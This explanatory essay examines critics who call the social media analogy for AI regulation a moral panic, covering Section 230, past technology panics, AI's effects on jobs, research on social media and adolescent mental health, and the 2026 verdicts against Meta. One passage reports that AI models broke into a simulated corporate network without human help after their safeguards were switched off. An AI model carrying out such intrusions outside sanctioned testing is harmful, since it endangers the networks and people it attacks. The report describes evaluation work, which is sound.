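# Tech optimists who reject the social media analogy for AI as moral panic

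## The social media analogy and the people who reject it

The social media analogy is the argument that governments should regulate artificial intelligence early because they regulated social media too late and serious harm followed. Politicians in both main American parties use it, as do advocacy groups and some scholars. A loose group of writers opposes them and regards the alarm over AI as part of an old cycle, in which people fear an invention and later forget that they did. These writers include Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Adam Thierer, a policy analyst; Louis Anslow, who collects press clippings about past scares; and Mike Masnick, who founded the technology news site Techdirt. Their vocabulary is more alike than their positions, and they object to different parts of the analogy.

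### What the analogy claims

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, drew the analogy in June 2023 in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), the press release for a bill he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. He said that Congress could not make "the same mistakes with generative AI" that it had made with the big technology companies on Section 230. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other material on request, such as ChatGPT. Section 230 needs a longer explanation because much of the dispute is about it.

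Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Subsection (c)(1) gives an online service broad immunity for content that someone else provides, so the victim of a defamatory post can generally sue its author but not the site. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that moderates content in good faith. Congress was reacting to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 ruling by a New York trial court. The court held Prodigy responsible for defamatory remarks that a customer posted on one of its online bulletin boards because, as an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute explains, the company had tried to edit some of what its customers posted. Under that ruling, a company that left every post alone would run less risk than one that took down the worst. In 1997 a federal appeals court wrote in *Zeran v. America Online* that Congress had passed the law to "remove the disincentives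 to self-regulation created by the Stratton Oakmont decision".

The *Zeran* court also read the immunity very broadly. Under older law, a distributor such as a bookseller could be liable if it knew about harmful material and kept distributing it. After *Zeran*, a platform kept its immunity even when someone had told it about a specific harm and it chose to do nothing.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who is president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, built the fullest recent version of the analogy on this history. He testified before the Senate commerce committee on 18 March 2026, at a hearing on the law's thirtieth anniversary. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, left open whether the fault lay with the statute or with the judges who stretched it. Either way, he argued, Congress had enacted a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry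 rather than how, and had done so before Google existed and eight years before Facebook launched. He argued that two kinds of stagnation followed: courts never worked out a common law of platform liability, and Congress could never assemble the votes to amend the statute.

Carson thinks Congress would repeat the same error if it blocked state AI rules through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, and put nothing in their place. MacKenzie reports in *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230's Mistakes* that more than two dozen organisations have urged the Senate to reject such proposals. Carson would accept preemption only in exchange for a real federal framework. He suggests that agencies could set liability standards by category of risk, independent auditors could certify systems, and AI companies could be required to carry liability insurance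 priced according to what their systems can do.

The social media analogy supports regulating AI early only if three premises hold: social media did serious damage, early rules would have prevented it, and AI resembles social media in the respects that matter. A critic therefore has to refute only one, although there could still be other grounds for regulating AI.

Carson asserts the harm premise more than he argues for it. He mentions children victimised by predators, and he links teenagers' self-harm to the way platforms target users and hold their attention. Carson's *Learning From Section 230*, a footnoted version of the testimony, cites court rulings, a bill, some internet history and a law review article, but no research on harm to users. In *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, the political scientist Allison Stanger also says that the liability shield harms children,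 adds that it harms democracy, and concludes that Congress must repeal Section 230.

The remedy premise is harder to test because nobody can rerun 1996, and different people mean different things by it. *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, looks for lessons in social media's "unregulated evolution", which implies that there were too few rules. Carson makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Congress legislated early and enacted an immunity. By his own figures, either 7 or 16 per cent of Americans were online at the time (the two copies of his testimony differ). On one of the two readings he offers, ordinary lawsuits would have produced sensible rules case by case if Congress had left out subsection (c)(1). "Regulated too late" is therefore a poor summary of that history. Carson's position is also harder to dismiss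 as a demand for prior restraint, because lawsuits come after the harm.

Carson himself insists that AI companies differ greatly from social media platforms. A platform hosts what its users write, whereas an AI company trains, tunes and deploys a model, and so bears significant responsibility for its output. He concludes that the text of Section 230 already excludes AI output, and he wants Congress to make this explicit before a court decides otherwise. He draws the analogy because both industries were young when Congress considered shielding them, and nobody could foresee what they would become. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) draws a more specific parallel, which is that AI companies face accusations of political bias over the text and images their models produce, much as platforms did over how they ranked posts. Andreessen also emphasizes that parallel,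 but for the opposite purpose.

### Moral panic and technopanic

The critics' main charge is moral panic, which the British sociologist Stanley Cohen described in his influential 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, about the mod and rocker youth subcultures. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, quotes Cohen's definition at length. In that definition, a condition, episode or group emerges as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media portray it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians rally to defend morality, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. People may then forget the panic, or it may lead to lasting changes in law and social policy.

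That sequence can occur even when the threat is real. In the sense that matters to the AI debate, however, a moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the actual danger. Thierer adds this element of disproportion by borrowing the idea of threat inflation from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who apply it to elites that stir up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Anyone who calls the reaction to social media a moral panic has therefore already judged how dangerous social media is, so the label can't be used as evidence for or against the harm premise.

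Thierer uses "technopanic" to mean a moral panic about a new technology or medium, often one that young people have taken up. The alarm is about the technology itself as well as the content it carries. He draws on a 2008 essay by Alice Marwick, who found that technopanics focus on new media, treat young people's use of them as a pathology, and end in attempts to control either young people or the companies that serve them. Marwick was writing about MySpace, an early social network, so people have been calling fears about social media a panic almost since social media became popular.

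Thierer also gives a template for the reasoning he distrusts, adapted from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. A fear appeal presents a frightening situation, claims that a certain course of action will bring it about, and concludes that people must not take that course. Thierer's example is the case against letting children see violent films or play violent games. He objects that researchers still dispute the causal link, that upbringing or mental state may explain the violence, that children react differently to the same material, and that parents have milder tools than a ban. The same objections apply to social media, where the first three address the harm premise, the fourth addresses the remedy premise, and none addresses the likeness premise.

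### Four critics and their interests

Others outside this group of four also criticize the analogy. *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, expresses doubt in its title. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, criticizes the habit of calling for new statutes and agencies in response to every invention from the printing press to generative AI. But Andreessen, Thierer, Anslow and Masnick together make the main arguments against the analogy, and their circumstances differ a good deal.

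Marc Andreessen, who helped create the Mosaic web browser and co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's site in 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen published it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. The essay argues mostly from the history of panics, but it accepts the premise that AI is like social media. Andreessen describes having "a front row seat" to the "trust and safety" wars, the disputes over how platforms set and enforce rules on content and conduct, and he thinks activists are now making the same demands about AI.

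Andreessen draws the opposite lesson from Hawley. He grants that some restriction is unavoidable, since every country outlaws some content. But once a framework for restricting even terrible content exists, he argues, government agencies and pressure groups will push to extend it to ever more speech. In his account, pressure on platforms to censor caused the damage of the social media years. His argument is a reply to people who want AI companies to suppress misinformation, but a much weaker one to Carson, whose complaints concern predators, algorithmic targeting and product design.

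Andreessen has large interests in both a company that the analogy's proponents accuse of harm and the AI industry they want to regulate. He has sat on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, since June 2008, according to The Org's *Marc Andreessen*. Shareholders re-elected him on 27 May 2026 with about 96 per cent of the votes cast, for a term that runs to the next annual meeting, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). His official a16z biography, *Marc Andreessen*, lists eleven more boards, all of companies in the firm's portfolio, and he ends his essay by saying the firm is "thrilled" to back AI engineers.

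His firm is also active in policy. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*, reported that Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders, in June 2026, while his firm had billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps shape. But Stan (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe*, reported in August that the Justice Department was investigating whether the firm's partners sit on the boards of competing AI companies.

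Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He previously worked at the Mercatus Center, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, Heritage and Cato (R Street Institute, *Weekend Interview*), where scepticism of regulation is usual. He mainly disputes the remedy premise. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) describes two defaults policymakers can choose between. Under the precautionary principle, the law restricts a technology until its makers show that it is acceptably safe, which he likens to presuming it guilty until proven innocent. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and release new technology without prior approval, and targeted law deals with harms afterwards. He allows exceptions when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

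Thierer and Carson both seem to prefer acting after the harm, but they disagree about liability. *Section 230* (2024), a post on an anonymous blog, quotes Thierer as fearing that small AI firms and open-source developers "could be decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate" unless Congress extends Section 230 to AI tools. Hawley and Carson want Congress to exclude AI tools from Section 230. Thierer's policy of dealing with harms afterwards is weaker if the people harmed cannot sue.

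Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, created Pessimists Archive and supplies the history that the others draw on. The archive's stated purpose is to record and teach the history of technophobia and moral panics, on the theory that looking back at old fears is the best antidote to new ones. Anslow applies this lesson to social media. Freethink's *Louis Anslow* lists his article on the surgeon general who once warned that Pac-Man could make children violent, with the suggestion that officials may be making the same mistake again. In *Luddite Populism*, he and Tracinski discussed hostility to technology on both the left and the right. The archive favours technology, and its site lists organisations that back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". It is also not independent of Andreessen, who cites it in his essay as proof of the pattern and whose praise appears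 among the endorsements on its newsletter.

The label "tech optimist" fits Mike Masnick only loosely. He founded Techdirt and is a severe critic of Meta, though he has a stake in social media, having joined the board of Bluesky, a much smaller network, in 2024. He disputes the harm premise. Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms* takes up an argument by danah boyd, a researcher who has written a book on teenagers and social media, and suggests that critics have confused "the everyday risks of growing up online" with unavoidable harm. A risk may come to nothing, depending on the child and the circumstances, whereas a harm is an injury that someone has suffered. If that is right, a list of things that can go wrong for teenagers on Instagram does not show that Instagram injures teenagers in general. Whether it does is a question of evidence, which also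 lies behind the Los Angeles and New Mexico jury verdicts. The objection does not depend on any view of AI, so someone could agree with Masnick about Instagram and still favour strict rules for chatbots.

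## What past technology panics show about AI

Masnick's objection concerns Instagram, whereas Anslow and Andreessen argue about AI itself, mainly from history. They say that people have met one new technology after another with alarm, and that most of those alarms turned out to be exaggerated. Because the alarm over AI looks much like the earlier ones, they conclude that it is probably exaggerated too and that lawmakers should not act on it. Nobody seriously disputes that the earlier alarms happened, but people disagree about how much we can learn about AI from them.

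### The cases in the archive

Anslow mainly puts old fears next to new ones. He reproduces press clippings, and he and his guest writers compare the two in newsletter essays. His author page at Freethink lists articles on a campaign against manufactured ice, which opponents attacked as unnatural, and on an attempt to ban faked photographs in America in 1912. In an endorsement that Pessimists Archive reprints, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wonders whether the site will one day feature today's statements about human extinction.

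The closest precedent for the present debate is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener recalled in a 1959 speech Samuel Butler's prediction, from the 1860s, that machines would come to rule over people. Butler had been wrong so far, but Wiener thought machines had since improved so quickly that the danger was now real. Ten years earlier he had drafted an article for *The New York Times*, which never ran it, predicting factories with almost no employees and machines that would follow instructions to the letter, even when the instructions were wrong. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener that a machine has no will and produces only what someone has put into it. A clipping in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*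 carries the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Pessimists Archive concludes that Wiener's prophecies failed, as Butler's had.

Computers did not take over in the decades after Wiener's warning, but that is weak evidence against him. He warned that catastrophe would come nearer if machines became more and more capable, and the computers of those decades were nowhere near the level he had in mind. *AI panics*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, treats his 1950 book as the earliest "explicit and credible" warning about AI that the post's author knew of. In that book, Wiener expected machines to take over white-collar work as readily as manual work, a prediction few people would now find quaint. Reassurances recur too: Samuel's is nearly as old as Wiener's warning, and Andreessen repeated the substance of it in 2023.

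In the guest essay *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, McKenzie (2023) likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that population growth would bring mass famine. World population has since risen from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not come. McKenzie adds that governments acted on such fears, with forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. The example is strong because it shows a mistaken alarm doing terrible damage. But it is an odd choice for an archive of technophobia, since Ehrlich feared population growth, not technology, and better farming technology helped prove him wrong.

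McKenzie also makes a good objection to one of Yudkowsky's metaphors, and it doesn't depend on Ehrlich or any other history. Yudkowsky compares people fighting a rogue AI to a child playing chess against a computer. McKenzie objects that chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that a system can practise against itself millions of times.

### Why panics recur

Thierer, who is more interested in causes, begins with the psychology of risk, in which people give vivid events more weight than common ones, and adds six factors. Parents distrust what their children enjoy, and people remember the past as better than it was. Bad news sells. Advocacy groups use fear to raise money, and companies use it to sell protective products or get rivals regulated. Academics and critics may look down on popular tastes. People also tend to think that media influence others more than themselves (the third-person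 effect). Activists, researchers, journalists and politicians then reinforce one another in what Thierer calls a "fear cycle".

Thierer's example of a panic cycle that ended harmlessly is Gmail. When Google launched it in 2004, some privacy advocates wanted to ban matching advertisements to the words in an email. By mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service. Thierer tentatively suggests that such panics pass because new fears crowd out old ones, journalists lose interest or people adapt.

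*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a psychological study, provides some evidence for adaptation. It found that personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts young people. This helps Thierer explain why alarm rises and falls, but it also weakens the conclusions he and others draw from the fall. If people calm down because a technology has become familiar, they may also calm down about a harmful one.

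*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 report by Grady and Castro for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a four-stage "tech panic cycle". In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology, and fear stays low until critics raise the alarm. In "Rising Panic", journalists, politicians and threatened industries spread the alarm until it reaches "the height of hysteria". In "Deflating Fears", the public uses the product and finds that many of the predicted harms have not appeared. In "Moving On", the critics turn their worries to a newer technology. The report follows printed books, recorded sound and film through all four stages. It places generative AI in "Rising Panic" and advises lawmakers to pause any legislation aimed directly at it until "Moving On".

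The problem with this advice is that nobody can tell during a "Rising Panic" whether the fear will deflate. Grady and Castro chose three technologies that society has kept and come to value, and assumed AI would follow the same path. They object that a report in *The Brussels Times* about a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot implied a causal link and repeated what people once said about novels. Nineteenth-century newspapers did blame novels for suicides, but only evidence about the man and the chatbot could show whether the new claim was false too.

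### Andreessen's version

Andreessen (2023) made the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that a "full-blown" one about AI was under way. He conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that the existence of a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". But he argued that a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern and so makes serious problems harder to confront. Because of these concessions, he could not rest his case on history, and he went on to answer the main fears one at a time.

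He argues that the fear of extinction rests on a "category error". Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also calls the fear unscientific because the people who hold it do not say what would falsify it or how anyone would know that danger was near.

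The category error argument works against the idea of a machine that comes to hate people, but it does not answer Wiener's version, in which a machine does damage by carrying out an instruction too literally. That requires no life or malice, only a capable system and a badly specified task. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, points out that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits and mere code when he describes its risks. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen has not given a reason why it couldn't.

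Andreessen has a real economic argument about jobs. Machines raise productivity, he explains, which lowers prices. Customers then spend the money they save on other things, and businesses hire people to supply them. Wages also rise, because each worker produces more. The belief that a job done by a machine is a job lost rests on the lump of labour fallacy, which assumes there is a fixed amount of work to do. He notes that by late 2019, after two decades of panic about outsourcing and then automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

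This shows that the number of jobs is not fixed, but not that people will always be worth hiring for the new ones. Andreessen says that even if machines replaced all existing labour, new industries would then employ people and AI together, and that if AI took over that work as well, the cycle would repeat. He gives no reason why employers would keep choosing people. The argument is also about the whole economy in the long run, so a particular group could still have a bad decade.

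The 2026 findings on young workers are mixed. *No Widespread Displacement…*, an August paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. According to a November report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure. These results do not contradict Andreessen's claim about total employment, but they give young people in exposed occupations some reason to worry.

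In *The Education of a Doomer*, the blogger Borretti (2026) describes losing confidence in the historical argument. He had been optimistic about AI partly because automation has eliminated 99 per cent of the jobs people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment. By September 2026 he was "extremely concerned", and economics is the first subject on which he says his views shifted.

### What alarm can and cannot tell anyone

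If Andreessen is right that every important technology sets off a panic, then the panic cannot help anyone tell harmful technologies from harmless ones.

A hypothetical example shows that little changes if the rule has exceptions. Suppose that 20 per cent of 1,000 new technologies will do serious harm, and that people are alarmed by 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 80 per cent of the harmless ones.

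| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 technologies that cause alarm, 190 are harmful, or about 23 per cent. Someone who learns that people fear a technology should therefore raise their estimate of the probability of serious harm only from 20 to 23 per cent. This supports Thierer, whose six factors all produce fear whether or not there is danger. But it does not support the further conclusion that a feared technology is probably safer than people think, because the alarm slightly raises the estimate.

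A defender of the archive could argue that the history bears on the 20 per cent instead, because if most new technologies have done little serious harm, AI probably won't either. This is a better argument, but a collection of failed alarms isn't enough to estimate the figure. That would require a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, and some agreement on what counts as serious harm. Even a correct figure of 20 per cent would not be reassuring if the harm were very large.

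It also matters who is alarmed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers warn against half of the harmful technologies they build and a tenth of the harmless ones. Their warnings would then cover 100 harmful technologies and 80 harmless ones, so a technology they warned against would have about a 56 per cent chance of being harmful. It is an open question whether real expert warnings separate harmful technologies from harmless ones nearly that well. The Wiener case bears on that question, but it is only one case.

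### Alarms that were right and harms that people prevented

Jacobs asks in one of his notes whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where they appear in Pessimists Archive. Leaded petrol is an obvious candidate. In the 1920s the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton correctly warned that lead from car exhausts would poison the public. Dismissing Henderson's warning as fear of cars would have been a serious mistake. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban, and American regulators began to phase lead out of petrol only in the 1970s.

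People kept other fears from coming true by acting on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in a 1987 treaty, and the layer is now recovering. Someone who read the 1970s headlines but didn't know about the treaty might think this was another scare that came to nothing.

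Grady and Castro accept that fears which never came to pass may still have concerned real risks, which society and markets adapted to reduce. Their own cases support this. The American Federation of Musicians, afraid that records would put its members out of work, stopped them from recording in 1942 and lifted the ban in return for royalties. Film studios worked for years under a censorship code, so the panic about films subsided while their content was restricted. Grady and Castro would no doubt answer that Britain later relaxed its rules on violent videos and that many of the once-banned titles now look tame. That is a fair reply, and such evidence can settle this kind of question because it shows what happened both with the rules and without them.

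The psychologist Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, accepts the pattern but draws a different lesson from it. She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Preston compared them to alcoholics, much as some writers now compare social media to drugs. Orben's cycle also has four stages, but it ends less happily than Grady and Castro's. The public becomes worried. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists treat the technology as wholly new, so they start again without a theory or settled methods. Before they can offer useful guidance, another technology arrives and attention moves to it.

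On this account, a fear can disappear without anyone finding out whether it was justified. Orben thinks the delay holds up policies needed to ensure that technologies benefit society, and she wants research that can build on earlier work and reach policymakers sooner. Grady and Castro's advice to wait for the last stage therefore looks weak, since the passing of a panic may only mean that people have stopped asking whether the fear was justified. Orben also observes that utopian and dystopian predictions both assume that a technology affects everyone in the same way, however they use it. Andreessen's promise that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor fits that description as well as any newspaper scare does.

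### Whether AI belongs with earlier media

People who call AI different have to account for how often others have said the same, as Wiener did about Butler. Grady and Castro quote Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, as claiming that nobody was upset when bicycles appeared, though newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane. Harris may still be right about algorithms, but his mistake shows that critics can think a fear is new because they have forgotten the old ones.

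The optimists can also point to recent predictions that had not come true when expected. Anslow wrote in *The Daily Beast* in July 2024 that experts who had warned of electoral chaos from deepfakes, convincing fake images and recordings made with AI, were facing an anticlimax, though his headline ended with the word "Yet". He does not dismiss every fear about AI. McBride, in *New Podcast*, announces an interview with him that covers how to predict real technological risks and "the only AI fear worth serious consideration", which the announcement does not name. So Anslow, like Andreessen, allows for exceptions, and finding them requires examining the technology.

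What past panics show about AI depends largely on which earlier technologies AI is most like. Grady and Castro compare generative AI with books, records and films because all of them made new kinds of content cheap and plentiful. The comparison is reasonable for a program that writes stories or draws pictures, but much less so for AI systems that can take actions.

Unlike the novels and gramophone records that caused earlier panics, some AI models can break into a simulated company network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had done this without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network,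 and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result is evidence of a capability and not of real-world harm.

The result bears on several of the optimists' earlier claims. In 2013 Thierer counted talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" as threat inflation. He was criticising the fear that attacks would grow more sophisticated and that one would eventually be catastrophic. The institute's tests support the first prediction and leave the second open. Grady and Castro listed new cybersecurity threats among the real risks of AI, which is consistent with the tests. But they also described chatbots as only parroting existing text, and the institute found that both models had done original security research. Andreessen asked how anyone would know that danger was near, and a series of tests that one model fails and its successor passes is at least part of an answer.

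The people raising the alarm are different too. In Grady and Castro's history, they were often people threatened by a new technology, such as monks who copied manuscripts and musicians who played live. With AI, they include the heads of the companies that make it. A group of nonprofits cited company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity when it sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. In 2023, Andreessen argued that some executives who give such warnings want rules that would keep out competitors, and that some of AI's builders exaggerate the danger of their work to advertise its importance. Even if he is right about a particular executive's motives, the warning could still be correct.

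## Whether social media caused the harm

Warnings about AI are mostly forecasts, but teenagers have used social media for about two decades, so researchers can try to measure its effects on them. Masnick thinks the results do not support the lawmakers. He says nobody has shown that social media harms young people in general, and that laws and lawsuits based on that assumption will damage privacy, free speech and small websites. In an April post on *Mike Masnick's Techdirt Profile* (2026), he accepts that a small group of young people have serious problems with social media, and he wants better ways of finding them and better mental health care for them.

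### Risk and harm

On Techdirt, Masnick illustrates boyd's distinction between risk and harm with a deli across a busy street, four blocks from his childhood home. When he was small, his parents did not let him go there alone. Later they taught him to cross safely, then let him go with friends, and eventually by himself. A speeding car could still have hit him, but walking to the deli was not a harmful activity. Masnick thinks parents should treat Instagram much the same way. Boyd adds that children do not learn to manage online life just by reaching a certain age, which is an argument against age limits.

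The distinction leaves open how big the risk is. A commenter on Masnick's post objected that some risks outweigh the benefits, and that users could give up a recommendation algorithm and still have most of the service. Boyd herself thinks it is reasonable to ask whether particular design choices make certain harms more likely. So it is still necessary to find out how many young people social media injures, and how badly.

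### What the studies found

The result that sceptics cite most comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), which used three large surveys covering about 355,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such surveys in many defensible ways and may pick the one that suits them, so Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of analyses and looked at the full range of results. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being between adolescents. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Eating potatoes had a nearly equally negative association with well-being.

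The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt objects that this figure covers television and games as well as social media, and boys as well as girls. For girls and social media alone, he puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would account for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that in the early 2010s smartphones and social media replaced play-based childhood, causing a rise in teenage depression and anxiety in many countries.

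Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed the book in *Nature* and wrote that science did not support its central claim. She said hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Studies that followed young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used social media more, or differently. Haidt replied that he had relied on experiments as well as correlations. He also rejected the 2008 financial crisis as an alternative explanation, because American teenagers' mental health got worse while the economy was recovering.

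A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had come closer to Odgers's view in its report *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023). The committee concluded that the research it reviewed did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. But it described possible harms as well as benefits, and called for industry design standards and better access to company data.

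Correlations can't settle whether social media caused the harm. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, or a troubled home may cause both the unhappiness and the scrolling, so Haidt needs more than a correlation. But a weak correlation does not show that social media is harmless. Teenagers report their screen time inaccurately, which makes any real link look weaker, and comparisons between individuals miss a harm that falls on everybody. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers making such comparisons would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Haidt similarly argues that a girl who stays off social media may still suffer if all her friends have moved their social lives there.

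Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided some of these problems in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so the three economists could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges still waiting. Because they compared changes, lasting differences between colleges could not explain the result. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) The method also picks up effects on students who never joined, which a test of Haidt's argument has to include.

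In an experiment reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, and participants' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Their much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), included about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. People who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election improved by 0.060 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who deactivated it for only one week. The Instagram effect was 0.041 standard deviations. Exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect.

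Masnick therefore overstates his case when he writes, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, that researchers have tried over and over to find a causal link and failed "every time". A week later he quoted with approval a better summary, from a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina and the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who report "some, but not much, causal evidence of harm". These studies found real but small causal effects in college students and adults, whereas most of the proposed laws concern children. The college study also predates the smartphone app and the modern recommendation feed, and the experiments lasted only weeks. People who quit while their friends stayed may have gained less than if everyone had left together.

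Masnick also cites Costa Rica, which ranks fourth in the 2026 World Happiness Report although its people use social media as much as Americans do. He infers that a strong social fabric matters more than the apps. But his source, a newsletter, suggests that social media reinforces real-world connections in Costa Rica and may replace them in English-speaking countries. If so, social media could be harming people in the United States but not in Costa Rica.

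### Small averages and large harms

If leaving Instagram improved the mental health of one user in twenty by a full standard deviation and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.05 standard deviations, close to what Allcott and colleagues measured. The average would be the same if every user improved by 0.05 standard deviations, or if a tenth improved by a full standard deviation and a twentieth got worse by as much. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the average.

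Even a small effect can matter when it reaches enough people. If mental health scores follow a bell curve and clinicians classify the worst-off 10 per cent as ill, worsening everyone's score by 0.085 standard deviations raises that share to about 11.6 per cent. Among a million students, that is about 16,000 more cases.

Nesi describes people who might belong to a badly affected minority. She once studied suicidal adolescents in a hospital unit, many of whom had histories of abuse, bullying or poverty. Some used social media in ordinary ways, but a few had feeds full of posts about suicide, some of which romanticised it. In her view, social media almost certainly played some part in those patients' symptoms. Masnick accepts this, so on the facts he is closer to the people suing Meta than his tone suggests. He disagrees with them mainly about whether harm to a few justifies rules for everybody,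 especially when isolated teenagers, such as gay and transgender teenagers in hostile communities, depend on the same platforms for company.

### The verdicts of 2026

Two American juries found against social media companies in the same week. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. The New Mexico Department of Justice reports that the jurors counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million.

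The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M., half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta's share is 70 per cent and Google's is 30 per cent. She testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that her use had caused depression, self-harm, body dysmorphic disorder and social phobia. The jurors split 10 to 2 in her favour on every question, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases Regarding Product Safety and Children's Use*.

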